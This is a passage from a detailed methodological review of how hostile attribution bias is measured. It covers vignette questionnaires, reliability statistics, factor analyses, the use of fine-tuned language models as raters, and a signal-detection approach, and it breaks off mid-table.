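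Some researchers ask respondents to rate only hostile explanations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Hostile Attribution Bias Mediates the Relationship Between Structural Variations*, had 82 Chinese students rate two hostile explanations for each of the eight vignettes, from 0 to 3. When a friend lets out your secret, the friend may have wanted to expose it, or wanted you to feel stupid for asking them to keep it. In *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination Sequentially Mediate the Association*, respondents did the same for vignettes such as one in which someone they recognize cuts ahead of them in line at the coffee shop. If respondents never see a benign explanation, nothing reminds them that the act could have been an accident. That might matter a good deal if Milich and Dodge were right that such a reminder was enough to remove the bias in the clinic boys they studied.

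The students in Wang's study averaged 1.07 on the scale from 0 to 3. Someone who thinks malice is always possible but never likely could give a 1 every time and average about the same as someone who is convinced of malice in only three of eight vignettes. The average therefore doesn't mean that the students believed a third of the hostile explanations.

Coccaro's group later extended the questionnaire to cover more of the steps between noticing an event and acting on it. *Working memory guidance of visual attention to threat in offenders* used a shortened form with offenders, with vignettes about both direct aggression and rejection. In a vignette where someone scratches your car, you rate the four kinds of explanation, then how likely you would be to feel angry or otherwise upset, and how likely you would be to respond in a socially acceptable way, with open aggression, or with relational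 aggression. These ratings are scored separately, unlike those combined in the AIHQ's blame score.

Offenders were also the first people to take the Hostile Interpretations Questionnaire, another test based on vignettes. Simourd and Mamuza (2000), in *Hostile Interpretations Questionnaire*, gave it to 146 violent offenders in a Canadian federal prison as part of a psychological assessment before release. Prisoners hoping to be released have an obvious reason to look trusting, unlike the students who took the AIHQ for course credit and lost nothing by admitting that they suspected people.

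### Matching words to sentences

Some tests use a story of only one sentence. In the Word Sentence Association Paradigm, respondents see a word and an ambiguous sentence and decide whether the two are related. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms for Exploring Biased Interpretation* gives this example from the traditional version: the word "embarrassed" or "funny" appears, followed by the sentence "People laugh after something you said". Researchers can record both the answer and the response time.

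In *Measuring Hostile Interpretation Bias*, Dillon, Allan and colleagues adapted this task for research on anger and tested it in four studies, two with people from the general community. Their version, the WSAP-Hostility, might pair "Someone is in your way" with the word "inconsiderate". Respondents rate how well the word fits the sentence on a six-point scale. The form in *Association between free thyroxine and aggression* has 32 such pairs, some with a hostile word and some with a benign one.

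As with the children's stories, there are several ways to turn the answers into a score. In *The relationship between social media fatigue and online trolling behavior*, respondents rated 16 sentences with hostile words only. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, they rated 20 sentences twice, once with a hostile word and once with a benign word such as "accidental". The researchers there calculated both the average hostile rating and an interpretation bias score:

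interpretation bias = average hostile rating − average benign rating.

A respondent who averages 4 for the hostile words and 5 for the benign ones has a bias of −1, while one who averages 4 and 2 has a bias of +2. Their hostile averages are the same, but only the second respondent finds the hostile readings more fitting than the benign ones. Subtracting the benign average from the hostile one also removes some of the effect of a general habit of giving high ratings. Unfortunately, the main analyses in that study used only the hostile ratings, as did the study of trolling.

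It is less clear that these ratings measure a judgment of intent. A person who blocks an aisle while reading a label is inconsiderate but means no harm. Respondents may also think a word goes well with a sentence without believing it describes what happened, just as "burglar" goes well with "You hear a noise downstairs" even for someone who assumes the cat made it. Some respondents may also react to the word without really reading the sentence, as the review of these tasks points out.

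### Statements about people in general

Trait inventories are older than any of these tests. In 1954 Walter Cook and Donald Medley took 50 true-or-false statements from a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to identify teachers who would get along badly with their pupils. Researchers later used this scale, the Cook-Medley Hostility Scale, far beyond schools. Lyu and colleagues say its statements cover aggression, cynicism and the tendency to attribute hostile intentions. Because all 50 statements count toward one total, a quarrelsome person who trusts others can get the same score as a peaceful person who trusts nobody.

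Arnold Buss and Ann Durkee published an inventory in 1957 that separates different kinds of hostility. According to *Buss-Durkee Hostility Inventory*, a reference page from the rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, respondents mark 75 statements as true or false in about ten minutes. The statements form eight subscales: assault, indirect hostility, verbal hostility, irritability, negativism, resentment, suspicion and guilt. Suspicion is the closest to hostile attribution, but a large difference in total scores does not always mean a large difference in suspicion. In a sample of 150 students, men had higher totals than women (31.4 against 25.8) and scored about twice as high on assault (5.3 against 2.7), but their suspicion scores were similar (3.7 against 3.4).

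In 1992 Buss and Mark Perry published a shorter replacement, the Aggression Questionnaire. Respondents rate how characteristic each of 29 statements is of them, from 1 to 5. The subscales are physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. Two statements are scored in reverse, including "I can think of no reason for ever hitting a person." A revision from 2000 has 34 statements and adds a scale for indirect aggression. Neumann and colleagues describe their Buss-Perry questionnaire as having 34 statements, so they probably used this revision under the older name.

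Combs and colleagues are only partly right in arguing that the Buss inventories measure how hostile people feel and not how hostile they think others are. Kastner's reprint of the Buss-Perry questionnaire includes a statement about sometimes feeling bitter, but also two statements about other people's motives: "I am suspicious of overly friendly strangers" and "When people are especially nice, I wonder what they want".

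When researchers use the Buss-Perry total to measure aggression, as Neumann and colleagues did, part of any correlation with hostile attribution may arise just because both scores partly reflect suspicion. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the 14 statements about physical and verbal aggression.

### Why distrusting people differs from misreading an event

One Buss-Perry statement is "I sometimes feel that people are laughing at me behind my back," which is much like the vignette about the teenagers. A woman whose colleagues really do mock her will agree with the statement, and so will a woman who takes every burst of laughter personally. They are answering about different colleagues, and the researcher knows nothing about either group. In the AIHQ, both women read about the same teenagers. The mocked woman's bad experiences may still affect her answer, but she is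 given the same facts as everyone else.

Trait inventories also require respondents to know what they are like, and Lyu and colleagues note that people aren't always reliable judges of this. The problem is worse than usual with hostile attribution, because someone who mistakes accidents for insults will remember them as insults and honestly report them that way.

A person can distrust others without thinking they mean harm. A cynic may believe that most people would lie to get ahead but doubt that anyone would go to the trouble of hurting him. If someone spills his coffee, he may conclude that the person was thinking only about the meeting, which Coccaro's questionnaire counts as a nonhostile explanation. Conversely, a woman who generally thinks well of people may be so anxious in her third week at a new job that she takes a co-worker's silence as a snub.

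General beliefs affect answers to event-based tests, especially when a vignette gives no clue to the other person's intent. If one man believes that 30% of the strangers who bump into him do it deliberately, and another believes that 5% do, they may well answer an ambiguous vignette differently even if they are equally good at reading people. Accidental vignettes are a better test of how well someone reads people, because they have a right answer. A friend who slips on the ice did not mean to knock you over, and a respondent who thinks otherwise has misread the event, whatever he believes about people in general. The students in the original AIHQ study almost never made this mistake. Their average hostility score on the accidental vignettes was 1.1, on a scale that starts at 1, so these vignettes can reveal a clear misreading but do little to distinguish between ordinary students.

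## How consistent the scores are

Published alphas for tests of hostile attribution range from about .24 to .96. The highest come from questionnaires on which students circle numbers, and the lowest come from raters' scores of written answers. A high alpha is desirable, but it can have causes unrelated to hostile attribution.

### What raises alpha

The simple formula for alpha, which uses only the number of items and their average correlation, is exact when all items vary equally. The general formula for a test of k items is

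alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. If each respondent answers all k items identically, the variance of the total is k² times that of a single item. The fraction is then 1/k, and alpha is 1.

Iselin and colleagues, for example, gave ten stories to children in three countries. At about age 11, the children called 4.3 of the provocations deliberate on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the variance of the total was about 5.3. If a share p of children answer "on purpose" to a story, that item's variance is p × (1 − p). If p had been .43 for every story, each item would have had a variance of .245, and the ten together 2.45. Alpha would then be 10/9 × (1 − 2.45/5.3), or about .60. The actual value was .63, presumably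 because some stories drew more hostile answers than others, which lowers the sum of the item variances.

An alpha of .63 from ten stories means that the answers to any two stories correlate at only about .15 on average. Reaching an alpha of .80 would take about 24 stories of the same quality in total, and few children would think carefully about the last ten.

The adult tests often include near-duplicate questions, which also raise alpha. Combs and colleagues found that the AIHQ ratings of intent, anger and blame correlate above .70. In the Chinese version of Coccaro's questionnaire, a student who is sure that a friend leaked a secret out of malice will probably rate both hostile explanations high, although the student has made only one judgment.

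A habit of using one end of the scale can also make scores consistent, even if the ratings involve no judgment of hostility. Suppose students rate 16 items without regard to what the items say. A fifth of the variance in each item's ratings comes from a personal habit of circling high or low numbers, and the rest is chance. The ratings of any two items then correlate at .20, and alpha is 16 × .20 / (1 + 15 × .20), or .80, which most researchers would call good. If the same students filled in a 16-item questionnaire about music in the same way, the two totals would also correlate at .80.

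Subtracting benign ratings from hostile ones would remove much of this effect, but many questionnaires for adults count only hostile items, so a respondent who tends to give high ratings to any item gets a high score for hostile attribution.

### Children's stories and adult questionnaires

In *Hostile attribution bias and angry rumination*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2019) gave 941 students the Chinese eight-vignette questionnaire twice, six months apart. *Is high exposure to antisocial media content associated with increased participation* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *The impact of negative life events on aggressive behavior in college students* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) both used the WSAP-Hostility, in which respondents rate how well a hostile word fits an ambiguous sentence. The table compares these papers' figures with those for the ten children's stories. Because longer tests have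 higher alphas, it also gives the average correlation between items that each alpha implies.

| Test | Respondents | Items | Alpha | Average correlation between items | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stories (Iselin and colleagues) | 566 children, at about 11 and 14 | 10 | .63, then .57 | .15, then .12 | .33 after about three years |
| Eight vignettes (Wang and colleagues) | 941 Chinese students | 16 | .88, then .91 | .31, then .39 | .61 after six months |
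| WSAP-Hostility (Qiu and colleagues) | 1,259 Chinese students | 16 | .93 | .47 | none |
| WSAP-Hostility (Yuan and Wang) | 651 Chinese students | 16 | .96 | .58 | none |

Alphas near .60 are common in interviews with children. *Validation of the Intention Attribution Test for Children (IAC)* (2023) gives a median alpha of .63 for the scales of another interview, the SIPI, although the hostile attribution score in its preschool version has an alpha of .76.

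The adult questionnaires give much more consistent scores, partly because they are longer. A rating from 1 to 6 also carries more information than a choice between "on purpose" and "by accident", and students probably answer more carefully than children. But all 16 items in each adult questionnaire are worded in the hostile direction, so some of the consistency may come from habits in using the scale.

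The other questionnaires in Yuan and Wang's survey add to this suspicion. Their 27-item list of negative life events also had an alpha of .96. The list covers several areas of life, and a student whose parents fight may not be failing exams or short of money. Such high agreement would be easier to understand if some students had marked high numbers throughout. Yuan and Wang did show that a single common factor cannot explain all the answers in their survey, but such a habit could still explain a fair part of them. They also list a maximum of 12.67 for an aggression subscale that runs from 1 to 5, so their data or their table contains at least one error.

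The retest correlations do not show which test is more stable, because children change a good deal between 11 and 14, while students have less time to change in six months. A habit of circling high numbers can also last six months, which would raise the retest correlation as well as alpha.

### The three AIHQ scores

The AIHQ gives each respondent a blame score, based on their own ratings, and hostility and aggression scores, based on how raters judge their written answers. In the original study, Combs and colleagues found that the blame scores had alphas of .85 for the intentional vignettes, .86 for the ambiguous ones and .84 for the accidental ones. For hostility and aggression, they reported how well the raters agreed with each other but not how consistent the scores were across vignettes.

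Later researchers found these two scores less consistent than the blame score. In *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation*, Pinkham, Penn and colleagues (2016) looked for good tests of social understanding for clinical trials. They gave the AIHQ and seven other tests to 179 outpatients with schizophrenia and 104 healthy adults, and repeated the tests two to four weeks later. The AIHQ was one of the three weakest tests.

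In *Revisiting the validity of measures of social cognitive bias in schizophrenia*, Buck, Pinkham and colleagues (2016) report that neither hostility scores nor aggression scores were stable enough from one visit to the next among participants who read only the five ambiguous vignettes. Ludwig, Pinkham and colleagues (2017), in *Social cognition psychometric evaluation (SCOPE) in people with early psychosis*, gave the same version to 38 patients and 39 healthy adults and found a much higher alpha for blame than for hostility or aggression.

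The largest set of figures comes from Buck, Iwanski and colleagues (2017), in *Improving measurement of attributional style in schizophrenia*. They tested 160 people with schizophrenia and 58 healthy adults, and retested 89 of the patients. The table covers only the ambiguous vignettes.

| Study | Blame alpha | Blame retest | Hostility alpha | Hostility retest | Aggression alpha | Aggression retest |
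|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combs and colleagues, students | .86 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Buck and colleagues, patients | .86 | .76 | .52 | .59 | .55 | .53 |
| Buck and colleagues, healthy adults | .87 | none | .28 | none | .25 | none |
| Ludwig and colleagues, patients | .86 | .74 | .50 | .53 | .26 | .24 |
| Ludwig and colleagues, healthy adults | .74 | .68 | .39 | .39 | .24 | .66 |

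In Ludwig's study, aggression scores were much more stable in healthy adults than in patients. However, the patients' test-retest correlation of .24 is based on only 34 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about −.1 to .5.

The low alphas for the hostility score matter most because that score comes closest to hostile attribution in the strict sense. An alpha of .52 from five vignettes implies an average correlation of .18 between them, not much higher than for the children's stories. How someone explains the teenagers' laughter therefore only weakly predicts how they will explain a co-worker's silence.

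One reason may be that a written answer doesn't show a person's doubt. Someone who thinks the teenagers were probably laughing at a joke, but might have been mocking him, may write "someone told a joke" and get the lowest hostility score, but on the rating scale he can circle a 3. The blame score also includes anger, and people may be more consistent in how easily they get angry than in what they think others intended.

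Hostility alphas are even lower in healthy adults, mainly because healthy adults differ less from one another. In Buck and colleagues' sample, the variance of the hostility totals was 11.0 among the patients and 5.9 among the healthy adults. If we take alpha as the share of variance that is not error, the error variance was somewhat lower in the healthy adults (4.2, compared with 5.3 in the patients), but the variance from real differences between people was much lower (1.6, compared with 5.7). Reliability therefore depends on the group as well as the test, and an alpha from a psychiatric clinic may not hold for college students.

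Aggression scores can have a retest correlation of .66 and an alpha of .24 in the same group. For example, a man might always confront teenagers who laugh at him and never a co-worker who ignores him. His answers differ between vignettes, which lowers alpha, but they are the same a month later, which raises the retest correlation. He may also repeat his answers because he remembers what he wrote the first time.

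A retest correlation doesn't show whether scores changed overall, because it stays perfect if everyone's score falls by the same amount. Ludwig and colleagues found that healthy adults' blame scores improved significantly between two visits about a month apart, without any treatment. A researcher who tested a therapy without a control group could mistake such a change for a benefit of the therapy.

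### A longer test without raters

Pinkham's team advised caution about using the AIHQ in clinical trials, partly because its scores were unrelated to how well patients managed daily life. To improve the questionnaire, Buck and colleagues recommend adding the five accidental vignettes to the five ambiguous ones and relying on the blame score. Researchers who want more detail and have the time can still collect and rate written answers.

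With ten vignettes, the patients' blame alpha rose from .86 to .90 and their retest correlation from .76 to .82. These gains are real but smaller than they could have been. If a test has reliability R, doubling it with equally good items that measure the same thing should give

2R / (1 + R),

which is .92 for an R of .86, and .86 for an R of .76. The accidental vignettes were less stable by themselves, with a retest correlation of .67, and they probably measure something slightly different. When a friend slips on the ice and knocks you over, there is little intent to judge, so differences in blame scores depend more on how angry people get.

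The hostility score gained more from the extra vignettes, but it started much lower. Among patients, its alpha rose from .52 to .63 and its retest correlation from .59 to .71. Even so, the ten vignettes were no more consistent than the five accidental ones alone (alpha = .64). Among healthy adults, the alpha for all ten was only .36.

The study also can't show that accidental vignettes are the best ones to add. Buck and colleagues point out that five additional ambiguous vignettes might have worked just as well, and that participants always read the accidental ones last.

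### Human raters and language models

Disagreement between raters is not the main reason for the low hostility and aggression alphas. Two raters can agree on every score even when a respondent's scores vary from one answer to the next. Researchers usually measure agreement on the AIHQ with an intraclass correlation, the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between respondents. Combs and colleagues showed their two raters examples of high and low scores beforehand, and got values of .91 to .99 for hostility and .93 to .99 for aggression. In a check on 50 respondents, Buck and colleagues got values above .80 for both scores, although the alphas of their healthy group were below .30.

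To replace human raters, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on the answers of 84 adults, then used them to score the answers of 86 others. They averaged the models' scores for each person over the vignettes and compared the result with the average of two human raters.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was the better model, with correlations of .93 for hostility and .96 for aggression. The two human raters correlated with each other at .87 and .93. This comparison flatters the model a little, because an average of two raters contains less error than one rater's scores. If two raters correlate at r, an equally good third rater should correlate with their average at

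r / √((1 + r) / 2).

That gives .90 for hostility and .95 for aggression, so the model still did slightly better than another trained person probably would have. Without fine-tuning, it reached .84 and .89. Fine-tuning helped Flan-T5-Large much more, raising its result on hostility from .48 to .87.

These figures are for people's average scores. Errors on individual answers partly cancel out in an average, so the model may be less accurate when it scores a single answer.

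A second sample of 146 students, whose answers other people had rated, was a harder test. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo's aggression scores still correlated highly with the human ratings for the intentional vignettes (.92) and the accidental ones (.89), but the correlation fell to .54 for the ambiguous ones. For hostility, the correlations were between .71 and .77 for all three kinds of vignette.

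Lyu and colleagues suggest that responses to ambiguous vignettes are harder to interpret, since the human raters also agreed less about them. That can explain only part of the drop, because the raters still correlated at .78, so a third rater should have reached about .82. The rest may come from scoring habits the model learned from the first pair of raters, for instance in how they scored mild responses like asking the teenagers what was so funny. Anyone using such a model on a new group should also have people score some of the answers.

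GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and a current model might score the answers well given only the scoring rules. But even a perfect automatic rater would not raise the low alphas, because most of the inconsistency is in the respondents' answers.

### How unreliable scores weaken correlations

Random error multiplies the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and the errors in the two tests are unrelated. On average, the errors leave the covariance of the scores unchanged, but they increase the standard deviation of each. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from true values, so the standard deviation of the true values is √reliability times that of the scores. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so random error multiplies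 it by √reliability for each test.

If the true correlation between hostile attribution and aggression is .30, and the reliabilities of the two measures are .60 and .80, the observed correlation will be about .30 × √.48, or .21. A researcher needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 at the usual level of significance, and about 180 to detect one of .21. If the researcher measures hostile attribution with the AIHQ hostility score, which has an alpha of .28 in healthy adults, the observed correlation would be about .14, and the study would need nearly 400 people.

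The same rule also works in reverse. The children's scores at 11 and 14 correlated at .33, with alphas of .63 and .57. Dividing .33 by √(.63 × .57) gives .55, so the children's tendency to see hostility may be a good deal more stable than the raw correlation implies. The same correction raises the Chinese students' six-month correlation less, from .61 to .68, because their questionnaire has less measurement error. The estimate of .55 may be somewhat too high because the children heard the same ten stories both times. A lasting reaction to one particular story raises the retest correlation, but alpha counts it as error.

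All of this assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. When people fill in both questionnaires themselves, a habit of circling high numbers can affect both scores and make the observed correlation higher than the true one. In the survey by Yuan and Wang, hostile attribution, anger rumination, negative life events and aggression correlated with one another at .60 or more, and there is no way to tell how much of this came from such habits. Iselin and colleagues avoided the problem by asking parents about their children's aggression, since a child's answering habits cannot affect the parents' ratings.

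## What the scores measure

Someone may score high on the AIHQ twice, a month apart, because they are quick to see malice in people, because they are irritable or unhappy, or because they have trouble following the stories. There may also be no single trait behind the score, with different people reacting strongly to different mishaps.

### One tendency or five reactions

Researchers use factor analysis to work out how few underlying variables could produce the correlations among a set of answers. The five ambiguous AIHQ vignettes have 15 ratings, because respondents rate intent, anger and blame for each one. If intent, anger and blame were three separate tendencies, the ratings would correlate most strongly within each type. If a single tendency lay behind all 15 ratings, one factor would be enough to explain the correlations.

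*What Does the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire Really Measure?* (2018) tested this with 108 offenders and 161 people from the general population, and found that the answers grouped by vignette rather than in either pattern. The three ratings of the silent co-worker correlated with one another, as did the three ratings of the laughing teenagers.

Zajenkowska, Rogoza and colleagues (2021), in *Situational context influences the degree of hostile attributions*, found the same grouping in 271 people with schizophrenia, 100 with autism and 233 with neither. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well a model matches the data; it is 1 for a perfect match and by convention should exceed .90. Across the three groups, the CFI was .45 to .51 for a model with a single factor and .83 to .88 for a model with one factor per vignette, which fit much better but still fell short of .90.

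Zajenkowska and colleagues go too far in concluding that hostile attribution depends on the situation and is not a stable trait, because the questionnaire almost guarantees part of their result. Anyone who decides that the co-worker snubbed her on purpose will probably also be angry and blame the co-worker, since all three ratings concern the same imagined event. A one-factor model does not account for this. The five-factor model also lets the factors correlate, so it is compatible with a general tendency toward hostile attribution. Among the people with neither diagnosis, the alpha across the five vignettes was .68, which implies a weak positive correlation, averaging about .30, between the scores for any two vignettes.

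The vignettes draw different reactions. People with neither diagnosis gave the teenagers an average blame score of 1.7 and the important person who had taken the day off 2.7. People with schizophrenia gave their highest average, 3.1, to a friend who doesn't return a call for a week. Zajenkowska and colleagues attribute these differences to the relationship with the other person. But each relationship appears in only one vignette, so people may be reacting to the unreturned call more than to the friend.

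A further model, with the five vignette factors plus one factor each for the intent, anger and blame questions, fit very well (CFI about .97). Zajenkowska and colleagues treat the three added factors as a nuisance that comes from repeating the same questions. But a general readiness to see intent would also raise someone's intent ratings in all five vignettes. So would a habit of circling high numbers, and the model doesn't separate the two. With the added factors included, the three groups no longer differed on any of the vignettes. The higher scores of people with schizophrenia may therefore come from a general suspicion, or only from how they use the rating scales.

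The evidence for a single disposition comes mostly from other questionnaires. Wang and colleagues report that one factor fits the Chinese eight-vignette questionnaire almost perfectly (CFI = .999, n = 913). The 2019 study of 941 students, also by Wang and colleagues, has the same fit figures to the third decimal, so it can hardly count as independent confirmation.

The researchers can't have fitted a plain one-factor model to the 16 separate ratings, because the two fit indices are too far apart. Both papers give a CFI of .999 and a TLI of .997, which are misfits of .001 and .003. The TLI multiplies the CFI's misfit by a ratio that depends on the size of the model. For 16 items and one factor, that ratio is 120/104, or about 1.15. Here it is about 3, and rounding can't bring it below 1.6. The researchers may have averaged the items into four bundles, for which the ratio is exactly 3, or let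 many pairs of items correlate beyond what the factor explains. Either step would hide the differences between vignettes that stood out in the AIHQ.

Johansson and colleagues' study of Finnish twins and sisters provides better support. Ratings of the directly hostile explanations correlated at .76 with ratings of the indirectly hostile ones. Women who suspected one kind of malice evidently tended to suspect the other, although using the same rating scale for both would also raise the correlation.

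Researchers have also analyzed the AIHQ together with tests of other social abilities, such as recognizing emotions. Zajenkowska and colleagues note that the AIHQ scores consistently formed one factor of their own in those studies. This is compatible with the five-factor result. People seem to have a modest general tendency to see hostility, along with stronger reactions to particular mishaps, and the mishaps matter more when there are only five.

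### Skill at reading intentions

A child who can't work out what other people intend may judge them by what happens. If a tower falls, the child may think the boy who touched it is mean. Dodge suggested in 2006 that this might explain hostile attribution in young children.

van Dijk, Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Was it meant to be mean?*, tested the idea with 151 Dutch children aged 3 to 7. The children first heard four ambiguous stories and said whether the other child was not mean (0), a little mean (1) or very mean (2). They then heard four stories that stated the intention outright. In one set, a boy wants either to help with your block tower or to destroy it. He puts a block on top, and the tower either stands or collapses. Each child heard all four combinations of intention and outcome, so the researchers could measure how much the child's answers depended on each. They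 also tested whether the children understood that people can have false beliefs, for example that someone who hasn't looked inside a pencil box full of balloons will expect pencils.

Children who understood false beliefs paid more attention to the stated intention. But hostile attribution in the ambiguous stories was nearly unrelated to understanding false beliefs (r = −.08). Its correlation with the use of intention was −.15, which could be chance, though the true value could also be as strong as −.30. Its correlation with the use of outcomes was clearer (r = .25), so children who saw more hostility in the ambiguous stories also tended to change their judgments more when the tower fell.

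In a second study, 85 children played a game with hand puppets that gave them "cool" or "dull" stickers. A puppet might choose a cool sticker, find it torn, and have to give the child a dull one, which combined a good intention with a bad outcome. In the test of hostile attribution, another puppet picked a dull sticker from two that the child couldn't see. Hostile attribution again correlated with the use of outcomes (.30) and hardly at all with the use of intention (.08).

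These results count against the idea that suspicious children can't understand intentions, at least when someone states them. When one child bumps another in real life, the cues are subtler, such as a glance or a grin, and van Dijk and colleagues say their studies don't show whether suspicious children miss those. The scores are also hard to interpret because every ambiguous provocation ends badly. A child who calls people mean whenever something bad happens will get a high score without judging anyone's intent.

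In older respondents, too, the scores may partly reflect skill. *Relationship of neurocognitive ability, perspective taking, and psychoticism with hostile attribution bias*, which used a Korean version of the AIHQ, proposes that cognitive ability affects hostile attribution through theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want.

### Verbal ability and mood

van Dijk and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three-year-olds with a poor grasp of false beliefs saw more hostility two years later, but only if the test required them to use words like "want" and "think". That suggests language may be involved. Buck and colleagues gave their patients with schizophrenia a test of reading words, and those who read worse had slightly higher blame scores (r = −.17 for the ambiguous vignettes and −.21 for the accidental ones). When the researchers adjusted for reading, blame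 was no longer significantly related to how hostile and suspicious the patients seemed to clinicians.

This is a smaller problem for the AIHQ than it sounds. The original correlation between ambiguous blame and clinicians' ratings was only .17. With about 160 patients, a correlation has to reach .16 to be significant, so a tiny reduction was enough to make it nonsignificant. Reading also can't explain the whole correlation. A third variable accounts for a correlation only up to the product of its own correlations with the two measures. Reading correlated at −.17 with blame, so it would have to correlate at −1 with the clinicians' ratings to account for all of the .17.

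A more troubling result from the same study is that blame scores for the accidental vignettes correlated more strongly with performance on everyday tasks (−.40) than with clinicians' ratings of hostility and suspicion (.12). The patients acted out these tasks, such as leaving a message to reschedule a doctor's appointment. The correlation with task performance held up after the adjustment for reading. If the blame score measured suspicion, one would expect it to correlate more strongly with the clinicians' ratings. Perhaps some patients who blamed a friend for slipping on the ice had trouble following the story in ways that a word-reading test doesn't detect.

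General bitterness is another possible cause of high scores. In the original AIHQ study, Combs and colleagues found that students' blame scores for the ambiguous vignettes correlated at .44 with paranoia and at .35 with a scale of hostile feelings, with items such as "I feel bitter about things". The raters' hostility scores correlated at .29 with paranoia but only .12 with hostile feelings. One would expect this pattern if the blame score also measures the respondent's own anger.

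Combs and colleagues then predicted paranoia from gender, ethnicity, hostile feelings, unusual beliefs and a tendency to blame people instead of circumstances. These accounted for 44% of the variance. Adding the three AIHQ scores for the ambiguous vignettes raised this to just under 50%, so the AIHQ does measure something beyond hostile feelings.

The AIHQ may still partly measure low mood. Combs and colleagues did not include a scale for depression or social anxiety, and Buck and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked hostile attribution to depression in people with psychosis. All the AIHQ events are unpleasant, so a person who takes every setback hard will rate them all worse. Researchers could check for this by adding pleasant events with unclear motives, such as an unexpected gift from a co-worker. A suspicious person would wonder what the co-worker wanted, while a gloomy person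 might only fail to enjoy the gift.

### Anger in the same questionnaire

People tend to get angrier at harm they think was deliberate. Neumann and colleagues used this to compare the AIHQ with the Epps scenarios in 85 adults with brain injuries. They took a strong correlation between attributions and anger within a test as evidence of its construct validity. These are the correlations for the ambiguous scenarios:

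| Correlation with anger | AIHQ | Epps scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | .57 | .63 |
| Hostility | .49 | .74 |
| Blame | .71 | .61 |

Neumann and colleagues conclude that the Epps correlations were significantly stronger in every comparison, but in their own figures the AIHQ has the higher correlation for blame. The difference for intent is small enough that researchers would usually attribute it to chance in a sample of 85 people. Only the difference for hostility is large, and hostility is the only judgment that respondents themselves rate in the Epps scenarios but not in the AIHQ.

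The higher Epps correlation may therefore come partly from habits in using the scale, and Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that using the same questionnaire for both measures could have inflated the correlations. The AIHQ's correlation is lower because the raters' hostility scores are less reliable. A perfect correlation with anger would be a bad sign, because the attribution score would then add no information beyond the anger score.

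Neumann and colleagues also combined each test's intent, hostility and blame scores to pick out people with above-average aggression on a separate questionnaire, the Buss-Perry. If you randomly choose one person from the more aggressive group and one from the rest, the Epps combination gives the more aggressive person the higher score 77% of the time and the AIHQ combination 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the tests could be chance, and both figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the weights for the combinations and calculated these percentages using the same 85 people.

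The psychologists who designed the Epps scenarios found that judging an act hostile was distinct from judging it merely intentional. They also found some evidence that people judge in two steps, first whether the act was intentional and then whether the intention was hostile.

It is less clear which step matters more for aggression. In Neumann's combination for all 21 scenarios, intent had a large positive weight and hostility had a small negative one. For the ambiguous scenarios alone, the two weights were about equal. Neither result settles the question, because weights for closely related ratings are unstable in a sample of 85.

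### Answers without evidence

Suppose a test did measure only beliefs about intent, free of anger, mood and misunderstanding. A high score still wouldn't show that the person had made a mistake. The reason is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, which says how someone should revise a belief in the light of new facts:

odds of hostile intent after the story = odds before the story × (probability of the facts if the intent was hostile / probability of the facts if it was harmless).

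In a perfectly ambiguous story, the facts are equally likely whether or not the person meant harm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the facts don't change the respondent's odds of hostile intent. The answer shows only what the respondent already expected of people.

That expectation may be accurate. Suppose 60% of the bumps Tom gets at school are deliberate, but only 10% of Sam's are. If both boys know this and try to give the more likely answer, Tom will say "on purpose" to all ten stories and Sam to none. Tom looks extremely biased, yet he is right about his school. The forced choice also exaggerates the difference between the boys. Two boys with similar expectations, 55% and 45%, would also score ten and zero.

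van Dijk and colleagues suggest that children who hear ambiguous stories draw on expectations formed by experience. *Retrieval of negative autobiographical memories is associated with hostile attributions* links the two in people with schizophrenia. Neither finding shows that the expectations are accurate, because people may remember an accident as an attack. The boys whom Dodge and Frame watched at play are better evidence, since the ones who started the most attacks really were attacked the most.

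An accurate expectation can still do harm. If Tom hits back after every bump, he gives the other children a reason to go after him, which helps keep his expectation accurate. The same expectation may also be badly wrong when he changes schools. But a researcher can't call Tom's answers mistaken without knowing how often people bump him on purpose, and none of the standard tests measures that.

### Adding stories with a right answer

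Researchers can learn more by including stories in which the intention is clear, even if those stories are all accidents. In Buck's study, patients with schizophrenia had higher blame scores than healthy adults for both the ambiguous vignettes (d of about 0.74) and the accidental ones (about 0.55). On the raters' hostility scores, the difference was about 0.61 for the ambiguous vignettes but only 0.22 for the accidental ones, which could be due to chance. So the patients mostly recognized accidents, but they were angrier about them or blamed people more.

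With both intentional and accidental stories, a researcher can use signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments. It separates sensitivity, or how well someone tells hostile acts from harmless ones, from the criterion, or how readily they answer "hostile". Let H be the share of intentional stories that a person calls hostile, and F the share of accidental ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(.50) = 0, z(.80) = 0.84 and z(.20) = −0.84. Then

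sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a negative one means the person answers "hostile" readily. Suppose Anna calls 80% of the intentional stories and 20% of the accidental ones hostile. Her sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and her criterion is 0. Ben's rates are 95% and 50%, so his sensitivity is 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 and his criterion is −(1.64 + 0) / 2 = −0.82. Carla, whose rates are 60% and 40%, is much worse at telling the two kinds apart. The last column gives the share of hostile answers the theory predicts for ambiguous stories exactly halfway between the two kinds.

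| | Intentional stories called hostile | Accidental stories called hostile | Sensitivity | Criterion | Ambiguous stories called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
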